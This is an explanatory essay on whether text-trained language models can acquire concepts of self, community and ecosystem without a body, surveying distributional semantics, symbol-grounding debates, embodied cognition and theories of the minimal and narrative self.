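# Can systems trained on language acquire concepts of self, community and ecosystem without a body?

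## What the question asks and how a language model learns words

A language model is a neural network, a very large adjustable formula, that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Developers usually train it further to act as an assistant. Such a system can write competently about how hunger affects a person's temper, how to settle a quarrel with a neighbour, or why draining a wetland can cause floods downstream. But it has never been hungry, had a neighbour or visited a wetland. Does it have these concepts, or has it only learned how people use the words?

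Philosophers have long debated a version of this question, called the symbol grounding problem (how a symbol comes to be about anything other than more symbols). Self, community and ecosystem are awkward but useful test cases because people ordinarily learn these words while living the things they describe, whereas a language model separates the two. A person can learn about volcanoes entirely from books, but everyone who learns the word "self" already is one, grew up among other people, and lives in an ecosystem.

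Many cognitive scientists expected the separation to matter a great deal. Theories of embodied cognition hold that thinking depends on the body, and the cognitive scientist Sean Trott recalls in *Language models and the ineffable* that he therefore assumed reasoning about the world needs experience of it. His example is the sentence "When the rock smashed into the vase, it broke." He supposed that readers use their experience of handling rocks and vases to work out that "it" means the vase. Yet some models trained only on text respond to such sentences much as people do. Trott takes this as proof that learning from text can produce at least some of the behaviour that psychologists had treated as a sign of knowledge about the world. He does not conclude that people do it the same way, and he notes that people still outperform these models on such tasks.

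### How word counts turn into something like meaning

Linguists call the idea behind this the distributional hypothesis. The linguist Zellig Harris proposed in 1954 that words in similar contexts have similar meanings, and J. R. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes an everyday version, in which a reader gets a fair idea of an unknown word in an article from the sentences around it.

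To make a computer do this, count. Take three words and note how often each appears near "hunt", "forest" and "vote" in some collection of texts. The numbers here are invented:

| | hunt | forest | vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| deer | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| senator | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Each row is now a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in space. According to *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025), a common way to compare two such arrows is the cosine of the angle between them. This is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. For counts like these, the cosine ranges from 0, when two words share no contexts, to 1, when they have the same contexts in the same proportions.

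cos(wolf, deer) = (8×7 + 6×7 + 0×0) / (10 × 9.90) = 98 / 99.0 ≈ 0.99

cos(wolf, senator) = (8×1 + 6×0 + 0×9) / (10 × 9.06) = 8 / 90.6 ≈ 0.09

So a program with no experience of animals places wolves near deer and far from senators. Real systems of this type used thousands of context words, so most of the entries in each list were zero. Later methods replaced these long lists with short, dense ones called word embeddings. Word2vec, an influential early method from 2013, produced its vectors by training a small network to predict words. The individual numbers in such a vector no longer stand for particular context words, but according to *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) there is evidence that the vectors still carry the same patterns of co-occurrence, and words with similar meanings still end up close together.

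The 0.99 cosine between "wolf" and "deer" doesn't show which animal eats the other, because the cosine is the same in either order. This is a serious gap for the concepts at issue, since ecosystems and communities consist largely of relations with a direction, such as who eats, shelters or pollinates whom, or who lends to whom and who answers to whom. One older remedy was to count words by role. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes a model by Padó and colleagues that multiplies the probability that a verb comes with a given role, such as the thing the action happens to, by the probability that a given noun fills that role for that verb. Under this model, "deer" would score high as the thing killed and low as the killer. The method needs separate software to label the roles first.

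Next-word prediction needs no labels. A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for each position assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then penalises the model according to how little probability it gave to the token that did come next. The standard penalty is −log₂ p, in bits. Suppose that of 100 sentences beginning "The deer ate the", 97 continue with "grass" and 3, from fables, with "wolf". If a predictor has learned only that both words occur near "deer", it gives each a probability of 0.5, and its penalty is 1 bit per sentence. If it has learned what deer eat, it gives "grass" 0.97 and "wolf" 0.03, and its average penalty drops to about 0.19 bits. After "The wolf ate the", training favours "deer" in the same way. Because training adjusts the network to reduce the penalty, it pushes the network towards getting the food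 chain right, even though nobody supplied a food chain to learn. The network starts with a vector for "deer", and successive layers revise it using the other words in the passage and their order, which lets the network represent which animal eats which.

GPT-3, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, has 175 billion adjustable numbers. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) notes that predictions improve in an almost law-like way with the size of the network, the amount of text and the computing power used in training. The variety of the text also matters. Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues, in *The role of language in human and machine intelligence*, a symposium at the 2025 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, point out that people use language for everything from recipes to feelings to scientific findings, so a network has to learn a great deal of structure to reduce its errors across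 all these uses.

*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) tested whether networks merely memorise which words go together. It used speech addressed to children, with one kind of token for a thing in the surroundings and another for the spoken word. The researchers measured how much the first token improved the network's prediction of the second, and how well co-occurrence explained the improvement. The networks relied on co-occurrence early in training, but it explained later improvements less well, which suggests that they had come to use something richer. However, the surroundings were also represented by tokens, so the experiment tested what a network can learn from strings of symbols, without contact with the things they stand for.

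Language models also learn some kinds of knowledge from text better than others. In the same symposium, Anna Ivanova reports that they easily distinguish possible events from impossible ones but are less reliable at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. She also finds consistent gaps in their physical and spatial knowledge but, to her surprise, a good deal of information about social concepts. If that holds up, "community" may be easier to learn from text than "ecosystem", at least where the ecosystem involves the physical layout of a real place.

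### Four senses of having a concept

Disagreements about whether a language model "has" the concept of self are often about what having a concept means, not about the model. People use the phrase in at least four ways.

The least demanding sense of acquiring a concept is *using the word correctly in inference*, which means drawing the conclusions that competent speakers draw from it and rejecting those they reject. Another is *referring to the real thing*, so that the speaker's word is about actual marshes or actual people. A psychologist is more likely to mean *organising the concept as people do*, with the same features central and the same examples typical. A fourth sense is *knowing the thing from one's own case*, as someone who has been hungry knows hunger.

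| Sense | Self | Community | Ecosystem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the word correctly in inference | From "I slept all afternoon", concluding that the speaker missed the match | From "nobody in the village will speak to him", concluding that he'll struggle to borrow a ladder | From "the wolves have gone", concluding that there may soon be more deer and fewer saplings |
| Referring to the real thing | "I" picks out the system producing the sentence, as opposed to the people whose sentences it learned from | "The people of this valley" picks out those people, even if most of what others have written about them is false | "This marsh" picks out one particular marsh |
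| Organising the concept as people do | Treating one's body and memories as closer to oneself than one's job title, to the degree that people do | Ranking a village, a choir and an online forum as better or worse examples in the order people would | Listing the smell of mud and the noise of frogs alongside the nutrient cycle |
| Knowing the thing from one's own case | Feeling that the hurting hand is one's own | Having been relied on by others, or shut out by them | Having depended on a river through a dry summer |

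Experiencing what a word refers to and being able to draw inferences with the word are each possible without the other. A newborn feels hunger but can't infer anything with the word "hunger". Readers can draw many correct inferences about the birds and tides of a novelist's invented marsh, even though the marsh doesn't exist.

They also call for different evidence. Written questions provide evidence about inference, as do most tests of what models know about species or social groups. Trott explains why such tests have trouble measuring anything more. A text-only model takes in text and returns probabilities or more text, so researchers can only test it on things people can put into words, and a system could in principle have learned those things from words. It might, as he says, learn the map without knowing the territory. In the extreme case, which Trott takes from the philosopher Ned Block,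 a giant lookup table of questions and answers would pass. Researchers reduce this risk by rewording the questions in unexpected ways and by looking inside the network to see how it gets its answers.

A test score can't settle whether a system's words refer to anything. That depends on how the words reached the system, whether a camera or a tool links them to anything present, and which of these connections matter, a question on which philosophers disagree. The natural way to study how concepts are organised is to give people and models the same task, such as rating words or listing whatever a word brings to mind, and compare the results. The comparison needs a range of people because concepts also differ from person to person, as a birdwatcher's concept of a marsh differs from a commuter's.

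Knowledge from one's own case is the hardest to get evidence about. Trott quotes the literary scholar Elaine Scarry, who observes that people in pain grasp it effortlessly, while someone beside them can doubt that it exists. This is harder still with a language model, because its training text is full of first-person reports of pain, hunger and loneliness, and a good predictor will produce such reports whether or not it feels anything. An experiment that compares a model's reports about itself with what is happening inside the network gives better evidence than simply asking the model. Even then, a match would show only that the model has some access to its own states, not that it feels them.

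### What a body supplies

The objection that a language model has no body covers at least five things it could lack, and existing machines have some of these without the others.

Most obviously, a body provides sight, hearing, smell and touch, along with a sense of where one's limbs are and internal feelings such as hunger. It also allows action with feedback. An infant who pushes a cup and watches it fall learns which changes in the world follow from its own movements, which photographs of cups could not teach it. Bodies also have needs. They tire, starve and get injured, so things can go well or badly *for* them. A body is always in a particular place, sees from there and is exposed to the weather. Humans are also born among other people, who feed them, correct them, make promises to them and remember who kept their promises.

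A photograph in a training set provides a little of what the senses provide, from a viewpoint somebody else chose. A software agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again can act and get feedback, but only within a file system. Factory robots have more of what a body provides. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That job requires sensing, action and a physical location, but it doesn't require the robot to feel hunger or belong to the workforce around it. An assistant that talks to people all day interacts with others in a sense, though usually without the shared past that makes a promise matter.

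The concepts of self, community and ecosystem probably depend on different parts of what a body provides. The immediate sense of being the one who acts, which philosophers call the minimal self, seems to need action with feedback more than it needs neighbours. The narrative self, the life story a person tells, seems to need neighbours more. So anyone who argues that a model lacks one of these concepts because it has no body should name the missing part and explain why the concept needs it.

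### How current systems depart from text alone

A text-only model is trained on data that contain no images, sound or sensor readings. GPT-3 was one, and researchers still train small ones for experiments. The leading systems of 2026 are not text-only, as shown by the training data summaries that their developers publish under European Union law.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI says that the audio and video went in at least partly as transcripts, captions and metadata, which are text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, reports text and images on the same scale and no audio or video. Google went furthest from text. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models*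 (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, describes recorded speech and sound effects, and video as sequences of image frames.

These companies also train their models by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. A model makes attempts, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models learning this way to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, and both Anthropic and Google list reinforcement-learning data among their training material. The companies' publications are less clear about how much of this practice involves tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a reference page for developers, lists web search, a command shell and computer control among the tools the finished model can use, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* quotes the company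 on "targeted training for professional environments". Practice with tools is therefore very likely, though the system card's short account of training doesn't mention tools.

Newer flagship models have since come out, including the one announced in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and there is no sign of a return to text alone.

OpenAI and Anthropic both state that some of their training text now comes from earlier AI models. A current system therefore learns partly from the output of systems that had no bodies or neighbours, rather than only from the writing of people who have both.

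"Trained on text alone" therefore describes only older or smaller models, and is otherwise an idealised case. That case is still worth studying because it is the only clean way to find out what language can teach by itself. If a text-only model succeeds at a task, language was enough for that task. A success by GPT-6 Astra doesn't show this, since the images or the practice may explain it. But if a model trained on text and a billion images still gets the layout of a marsh wrong, then adding images was not enough, at least in the form that model received them.

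## Arguments over whether words need a body or a world to have meaning

The debate over symbol grounding began decades before systems like ChatGPT, which haven't settled it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### A dictionary for someone who knows no words

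In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean something to the computer itself, instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", a phrase that *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes. He called this the symbol grounding problem. His illustration was someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. His argument has two premises:

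1. A dictionary explains words only by means of other words.
2. A learner who doesn't yet know what any word stands for can't find out from words alone.
3. So the learner has to get the meaning of some words in another way, which Harnad took to be through the senses.

Harnad's argument requires only some words to be learned from experience. Suppose a tiny dictionary defines "marsh" as "wet ground", "wet" as "covered in water" and "water" as "what makes things wet". The last two definitions are circular, but a learner who already knows water and ground from experience can work out "wet" and then "marsh" without ever seeing a marsh. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, shows formally that such circles make it impossible to learn a whole dictionary from its definitions alone, but that a learner who already knows a suitable starting set of words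 can learn the rest. According to *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013), people probably acquire the starting set through direct sensory and bodily experience. So by Harnad's argument, a learner can acquire the word "ecosystem" without experiencing an ecosystem, but only by building on words learned from some other experience, which a text-only model lacks.

The best reply to Harnad is that his solution leaves the problem unsolved. As the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), linking the word "frog" to a stored image of a frog only links one thing inside the system to another. Something still has to explain how the image is about frogs, and that explanation may not involve the senses at all. They also note that Harnad aimed his argument at programs that manipulated symbols by hand-written rules, and that he hoped neural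 networks would help. But a language model builds its vectors from text, so they think the problem returns in a new form, the vector grounding problem.

Harnad's argument concerns one of the four senses of having a concept, referring to the real thing. It doesn't apply to correct inference, since someone shut in a room with the dictionary could still learn that whatever counts as a "marsh" also counts as "wet".

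### The octopus, and the reply from inferential role

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a learner with access to real conversation rather than definitions. Two English-speaking castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering the castaways itself.

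1. The octopus has access only to the form of the messages, meaning the signals and their order.
2. The meaning of a message is the link between its form and what the sender intends to communicate.
3. Nobody can work out that link from form alone.
4. So the octopus never learns what the messages mean, and neither does a model trained only on text.

Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail to answer convincingly when a castaway asked about something new, such as how to build a coconut catapult. That prediction has held up poorly, since language models often answer such questions plausibly, as Coelho Mollo and Millière observe. In their version of the story, the castaways may never notice that they are talking to the octopus. But the octopus still couldn't pick out the coconut from a row of objects.

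Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that picking things out isn't what gives most words their meaning. "Perpetual motion machine" means something although there could be no such machine. Their best example is the postage stamp. People can imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house for posting enormous parcels, or stamps made of scent for intelligent ants. Nobody who learned the word had considered all these objects, so the objects can't be what fixed the concept. What the stamps share is a role: someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. Philosophers call the pattern of conclusions that a word supports, and that support it, its inferential role. (Piantadosi and Hill use the broader term "conceptual role", for a concept's relations to other concepts.)

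They also argue that text contains evidence of these roles, because people's concepts helped produce it. They compare recovering the roles from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produces those movements. If meaning is largely a matter of role, and a model can recover roles from text, then a text-only model can learn much of what words mean. Lupyan and colleagues (2026) go further in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* They argue that language contains abstractions worked out by many generations of speakers, and that a powerful enough learner exposed to it acquires a compressed model of the world.

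"Community" is more like "postage stamp" than "coconut". A village, a choir and an online forum don't look alike, and each is a community mostly because of how its members relate to one another. So the reply works well for "community", at least for using the word correctly in inference.

One weakness in Piantadosi and Hill's argument is that much of their evidence consists of similarities between the arrangement of a model's vectors and people's judgements about which words are alike. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that philosophers who explain meaning by role have traditionally asked for more, including sensitivity to which conclusions follow from which statements. For example, a system could represent wolves and deer as related without being able to infer what follows when the wolves leave.

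The other weakness is that many different networks of concepts could be equally coherent, including one about a marsh that a novelist invented. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what makes a network of related words a network about *our* world. Even philosophers who explain meaning by inference usually allow for some contact with the world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) gives the example of "this is a cat", which should connect seeing a cat with what one says and then does. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, but they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, important for some concepts and not for others.

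### Reference inherited from other speakers

The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen offer a different reply. They accept that meaning needs reference but argue that reference is easier to achieve than it looks. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give the example of Luke, who first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano when he reads a sentence stating that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. The sentence is false, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this. Luke then texts the sentence to a friend. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that Luke has said something false *about Peano*. He has referred to Peano without having met him or knowing anything substantive and true about him. If ants happened to trace the same sentence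 in sand, they would have said nothing about anyone.

What Luke has and the ants lack is membership of a community whose use of the name goes back to the man. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had made a similar point about trees. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet if one of them points at an elm and says "that's a beech", the person is wrong, because the word means what experts use it for. From such cases Mandelkern and Linzen build their argument:

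1. A word refers to something because its history of use in a community leads back to that thing, whatever the particular speaker has experienced or believes.
2. The words in a model's training text have such histories.
3. So if a model counts as part of the community, its words can refer too, even though it has only ever received text.

Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that a model counts as part of the linguistic community. The most serious objection to their view is that referring to something may require intending to. Luke knows almost nothing about Peano, but he does mean to talk about whoever other people call "Peano". *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that their view doesn't follow directly from externalism, which shows that a speaker can refer to a thing without knowledge of it but leaves open whether a speaker can refer without intending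 to. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated this objection. They leave open whether a model could have such an intention, but answer that the intention must be very slight, since small children refer to things without any thoughts about linguistic communities.

If the argument works, a text-only model can use many words, such as "beech", "Peano" and the name of a particular river, to refer to the real thing, which is the second sense of having a concept. "I", "we" and "this marsh" are harder because what they refer to depends on who is speaking and where, and earlier use can't determine that.

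### Matching the shape of language to the shape of the world

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard has argued that the octopus could recover much of what words refer to from the arrangement of its word vectors. If the relations among words resemble those among the things they refer to, then aligning the two sets of relations shows which word goes with which thing.

A triangle shows how this could work. Suppose the vectors for "deer", "wolf" and "frog" lie at distances of 2, 3 and 4 from one another, and that a program that has only ever processed photographs places three kinds of animal at those same distances. The two triangles fit together in only one way, so anyone holding both can pair each word with an animal without a single labelled example. If all the distances were equal, six pairings would fit and the method would fail. Real arrangements have thousands of points and match only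 roughly. But Søgaard and two colleagues compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 networks trained only on images, and Coelho Mollo and Millière report that the two groups had broadly corresponding arrangements, which became more alike as the networks grew. (Other researchers have tried similar matching with colours and directions.)

The standard objection goes back to the mathematician Max Newman in 1928. If any relation counts, any collection with the right number of members can be made to match a given structure. Three pebbles will match the triangle if one is free to invent the "distances" between them. The match is informative only if the relation between things in the world is a real one, such as looking alike, chosen independently of the words. Information about that relation also has to come from somewhere. In the animal example it came from photographs, which the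 octopus doesn't have. So Søgaard's argument gives good reason to think that a text-only model would need very little contact with the world to connect its words to things, but it is less convincing as an argument that the model needs none.

### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that structure alone isn't enough for meaning, and they look to a model's history for what else is needed. They first distinguish five things that researchers call grounding.

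| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or internal state and the thing it is about | "Frog" and actual frogs |
| Sensorimotor | A word and traces of sensing or movement in the same mind | "Frog" and a memory of croaking |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Frog" and "amphibian" |
| Communicative | One speaker's understanding and another's | Two people agreeing that "the frog" means the one on the log |
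| Epistemic | A word and a store of facts | "Frog" and an entry in a species database |

They argue that only referential grounding connects representations to the world, because the other four kinds connect representations to other representations. To show that even very rich sensory data wouldn't be enough, they imagine a brain implant that records everything a person perceives and does. A network trained on millions of these recorded lifetimes would connect "frog" with the croak, the leap and the feel of wet skin. But it would have learned only to predict the next few seconds of a recording, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. It would never have interacted with a frog, even though the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does.

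So what does make an internal state about frogs? Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on a family of theories that explain this by a state's causes and history. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't *represent* fire, because smoke can't be mistaken. A nerve cell that detects edges can be mistaken, because evolution gave it a job at which it can fail. Their argument applies the same test to language models:

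1. An internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, and if evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carries that information.
2. People's dealings with the world shape what they write, so a model trained on their text has states that carry information about the world, if only indirectly.
3. Developers then fine-tune many models by having people rank their answers, partly for accuracy. This favours states that help the model get facts right.
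4. So some models trained only on text have states that represent things in the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière aren't much worried that a language model's contact with the world is indirect, since most people have never been near enriched uranium and can still talk about it. In a blog post on the final version of their paper, published in 2026, they concede that a language model's *complete* dependence on other people's contact with the world differs substantially from the biological case. They also accept that attaching a language model to a robot wouldn't by itself help the model refer to anything, but they find newer robots whose training ties together seeing, moving and succeeding a more interesting case.

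They add that a model's training history is so unlike a human life that its internal states might represent real features of the world that match none of our concepts. The model could then refer to something without sharing anyone's idea of it, and so without having the concept in the third sense, which requires organising it as people do.

### What a living body has at stake

Enactivists, who hold that minds arise from the activity of living things, think this account leaves out what makes anything matter to a creature. The biologist Francisco Varela gave the example of a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The sugar is food, rather than just a molecule, only because the bacterium needs it to stay alive.

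1. Things have significance for an organism because it has needs and can do well or badly.
2. Words get their meaning by linking up with contact that organisms already have with the things around them.
3. A language model has no needs and has had no such contact.
4. So its words have no meaning of their own.

Cojocariu (2026), a master's student in philosophy at the University of Bucharest, uses this kind of reasoning against Coelho Mollo and Millière in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* He points out that the theories they rely on gained credibility from cases involving animals such as frogs. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so evolution kept the frogs whose nerve cells tracked flies. Training keeps a language model's states because people approved of its sentences, and Cojocariu says the model therefore borrows the raters' connection to the world. A child, by contrast, knows cats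 by sight, touch and feeling before she learns the word "cat".

This seems right about where the connection comes from, but a borrowed connection may be enough. A fact about frogs affects the training if a rater checks an answer about frogs, finds it false and marks it down, but not if she rewards whatever sounds plausible. So the strength of Coelho Mollo and Millière's case depends partly on how carefully raters check, which researchers could find out. People also refer easily to things they have no stake in, such as the moons of Neptune. An enactivist can answer that those people have needs and first-hand contact with plenty of other things, and that their talk of Neptune depends on these. This is close to Harnad's point about the dictionary, and both depend on whether a speaker can borrow *all* of its contact with the world or only some.

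Cojocariu also concludes that no test conducted in language could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently good command of words. This protects his view from unfavourable test results, but it also means that a model's bad answers can't support it. He uses "grounding" to mean an organism's felt, concerned contact with things, which is closest to knowing something from one's own case. The enactivist argument is strongest for this kind of knowledge, since nobody has suggested that reading about hunger produces the feeling of hunger.

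### Whether people's own concepts depend on the body

Psychologists have made a related claim that experiments can test. Lawrence Barsalou's theory of perceptual symbols (1999) holds that thinking of something partly re-runs the brain activity involved in perceiving and handling it. Thinking of a frog, for example, partly replays what it looked and sounded like. Barsalou was responding to what *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes as the transduction problem of explaining how the mind translates experience into abstract symbols, if that is how it stores concepts. His theory removes the need for this translation. A text-only model has no perceptions to replay, so if Barsalou is right about people, the model's concepts differ in kind from theirs.

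George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, a linguist and a philosopher, extended the body's role to abstract ideas in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980). English speakers have *close* friends, give strangers a *warm* welcome, or treat them as *outsiders*. Lakoff and Johnson argue that people think this way as well as talk this way, understanding affection through bodily warmth and membership through being inside or outside a container. On this view, without bodily experience of warmth and containers, people would have nothing to build these abstract concepts from.

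The obvious reply to Lakoff and Johnson is that the metaphors are in the language. A model can learn from text that "warm" goes with welcomes and "cold" with rejection, and can extend the pattern to new sentences, without ever feeling cold. Lynn (2026) takes up a similar puzzle in *Conceptual Blending in Humans and Language Models*. Theories of embodied cognition link people's ability to blend two concepts into a new one to their bodies, yet language models produce blends that seem natural. This raises the question of whether models blend concepts differently from people.

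Brain imaging gives some support to the idea that people themselves work this way. Olaf Hauk and colleagues reported in 2004 that when people read words such as "lick", "pick" and "kick", parts of the brain's motor system became active in a pattern that roughly matched the tongue, fingers and feet. But this activity might be a consequence of understanding the word rather than part of understanding it. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza compared this activity in 2008 to the salivation of Pavlov's dogs at the sound of a bell, which nobody thinks was how the dogs recognised the sound.

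In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported an experiment in which people judged whether sentences made sense by moving a hand towards or away from their body. People answered faster when the movement matched the sentence, such as a pull for "open the drawer" or a push for "close the drawer". Many writers cited this action-sentence compatibility effect as evidence that understanding a sentence involves preparing to act. Richard Morey and colleagues, including Glenberg and Kaschak, later ran a replication across 18 laboratories, with the analysis planned in advance. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate, published in 2022, was essentially zero.

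This result removes one of the best-known pieces of evidence, but it doesn't affect the brain-imaging evidence or show that bodies are irrelevant to concepts. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) reads the wider literature as supporting the weak claim that *some* concepts partly consist of sensory or bodily representations, rather than the strong claim that all of them do. "Red" is a good candidate for such a concept, unlike "two", though what people blind from birth know about colour complicates even "red". Chalmers notes that Barsalou himself allows that an AI system might have concepts with no sensory component.

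The argument over brain scans tends to obscure differences between cultures. In a later paper, Barsalou lists learning from experience and the influence of situations on concepts among the core principles of grounded cognition, and says that they predict large cultural differences. If so, there is no single human concept of community or ecosystem for a model to match, and a model's concept could be close to one group's and far from another's.

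### Thinking with no senses at all

Chalmers's own argument, first given as a lecture in 2023, challenges the principle that nothing can think unless it has at some time been able to sense. He asks whether there could be a *pure thinker*, a being that thinks but has never had any senses, bodily feelings or mental images. In the eleventh century, Avicenna described a similar case, a man created floating in empty space with his sight covered and his limbs apart so that they can't feel one another. Avicenna claimed that the man would still be sure that he existed. The floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, since he has senses but isn't using them, so Chalmers removes the senses as well.

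1. We can coherently conceive of a being without senses that thinks about arithmetic, for example by judging that one plus one is two.
2. What we can coherently conceive of is possible, unless there is some particular reason to think otherwise.
3. The theories that might supply such a reason, including the strong versions of embodied and enactive cognition, are not well enough supported to do so.
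4. So thinking doesn't require senses.

The argument is most likely to fail at its second premise. Before anyone knew that water was H₂O, people could apparently conceive of water made of something else, and they were wrong about what was possible. Thinking may also have a hidden nature that involves sensing, in which case the being in the story does something that only resembles thinking. Chalmers accepts that we could discover this, but says the being would still be on a par with us in most ways that matter. He also grants that no actual human has been a pure thinker and that a baby born with no senses would probably never develop thought. His argument is about what is possible in principle, and he doesn't use it to claim that language models think.

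His account of what such a being could think about is more useful here. It could have the concepts of cause, object, part and law, so it could wonder what was causing its thoughts. It couldn't fully have the concepts of red, painful or loud, and probably not those of walking and dancing. Its idea of space would be mathematical. If it could also exchange text with people, it would be much more like a language model, and it could learn names and words for kinds from them, such as "Obama" and "water", roughly as Mandelkern and Linzen describe. It still couldn't look at something and think "that one", though it could think "the one you just mentioned".

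On this account, a being that only reads and writes could grasp a food web, since that is a structure of causes, and could learn from people which marsh the food web belonged to. It would only partly grasp the smell of the mud. It could also learn from people that other minds exist, and a good deal about how they treat one another. Chalmers sees no obvious obstacle to its thinking "I think, therefore I am", so it could have at least a bare concept of itself as the thinker, though that concept would not include bodily feelings such as pain in a hand.

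## What the concepts of self, community and ecosystem require

A being that can think "I think, therefore I am" has a concept of itself, but that concept doesn't include a body, a past or a name. Most people mean more than that by "self", and philosophers disagree about which of the other parts require a body. The dispute about "community" is mainly over promises and belonging, and the dispute about "ecosystem" is over whether people learn what one is by living in it.

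### The self of the moment and the self of the life story

In *Philosophical conceptions of the self* (2000), Gallagher sorted philosophers' main ideas of the self into two groups. The minimal self is the awareness of being the subject of a present experience, without a past or future. The narrative self includes a past and future, and comes from the stories that a person and others tell about that person's life.

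The minimal self has two parts, the feeling that it is your body moving (ownership) and the feeling that you caused the movement (agency). They usually go together, but if a stranger pushes you from behind, you feel ownership without agency. In a theory Gallagher describes, when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also makes a copy and uses it to predict the movement. If the prediction matches what the person intended, they feel that they caused the movement. A second check, using feedback from the senses after the movement starts, produces the feeling of ownership. If only the second check works, people feel their own arm move as if somebody else were moving it, which some people with schizophrenia report.

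The psychologist Christopher Frith extended this theory of the minimal self beyond muscles and senses to thinking, to explain patients who believe that other people put thoughts into their heads. "It's just like my mind working, but it isn't," one of them said. In Frith's version, the brain compares a thought with the intention to think it, which requires no movement. A machine could also make this kind of comparison. Gallagher describes a robot built by Jun Tani that constantly predicted what its sensors would register. Tani located its "self" in the moments when the predictions failed and the robot had to take its own state into account. Calling this a minimal self means dropping the requirement that a self be conscious.

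The philosopher Galen Strawson's concept of a minimal self requires consciousness but not a body. He describes this self as "a bare locus of consciousness, void of personality", which lasts only as long as a single stretch of experience. Gallagher thinks that a minimal self almost certainly depends on a brain and a body in an environment, though a person needn't know this to have a minimal self. *Minimal self-consciousness and the flying man argument* goes further and includes bodily self-awareness in the concept, while acknowledging complaints that the concept is poorly defined. So the disagreement over whether a minimal self needs a body is partly about how to define the term.

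Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies less than an hour old copy facial expressions, and Gallagher took this as a possible sign that humans are born with a bodily sense of self. To copy a face, a baby would have to find its own mouth without seeing it. But Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues followed 106 infants over their first weeks and reported in 2016 that they found no reliable imitation. Meltzoff and others dispute that study's methods.

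The narrative self looks much easier to have without a body, since it is made largely of words. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, dated her sense of being an "I" to learning language. The philosopher Daniel Dennett compares the narrative self to a centre of gravity. Engineers find it useful to calculate a chair's centre of gravity, though it isn't a physical part of the chair. He thinks the self is likewise a useful abstraction, the point where all the stories about a person meet.

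If that is all a narrative self is, a language model that tells a consistent story about itself could have one, and so could a fictional character such as Sherlock Holmes. Zakharova makes this point in *Missing the Subject* with a fictional character's diary, which can be very detailed even though nobody had the memories in it. A person's story differs because somebody lived through the events, even if the story gets them wrong. For example, after surgeons cut the connection between the two halves of a patient's brain, the left half would invent explanations for emotions that had started in the right. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, who studied these patients, still thinks that most people's life stories are at most "a bit fictional", because they are attempts to make sense of things that really happened.

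### Why a complete description leaves out "I"

The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Then he realised that he was the shopper. Perry (1979) asks in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* what he had learned. He already believed, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but that belief hadn't made him stop. Learning that "John Perry is making a mess" wouldn't have made him stop either, unless he also believed that *he* was John Perry. "I" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who says it, when or where. Perry calls it essential because no name or description can replace it in explaining why he stopped.

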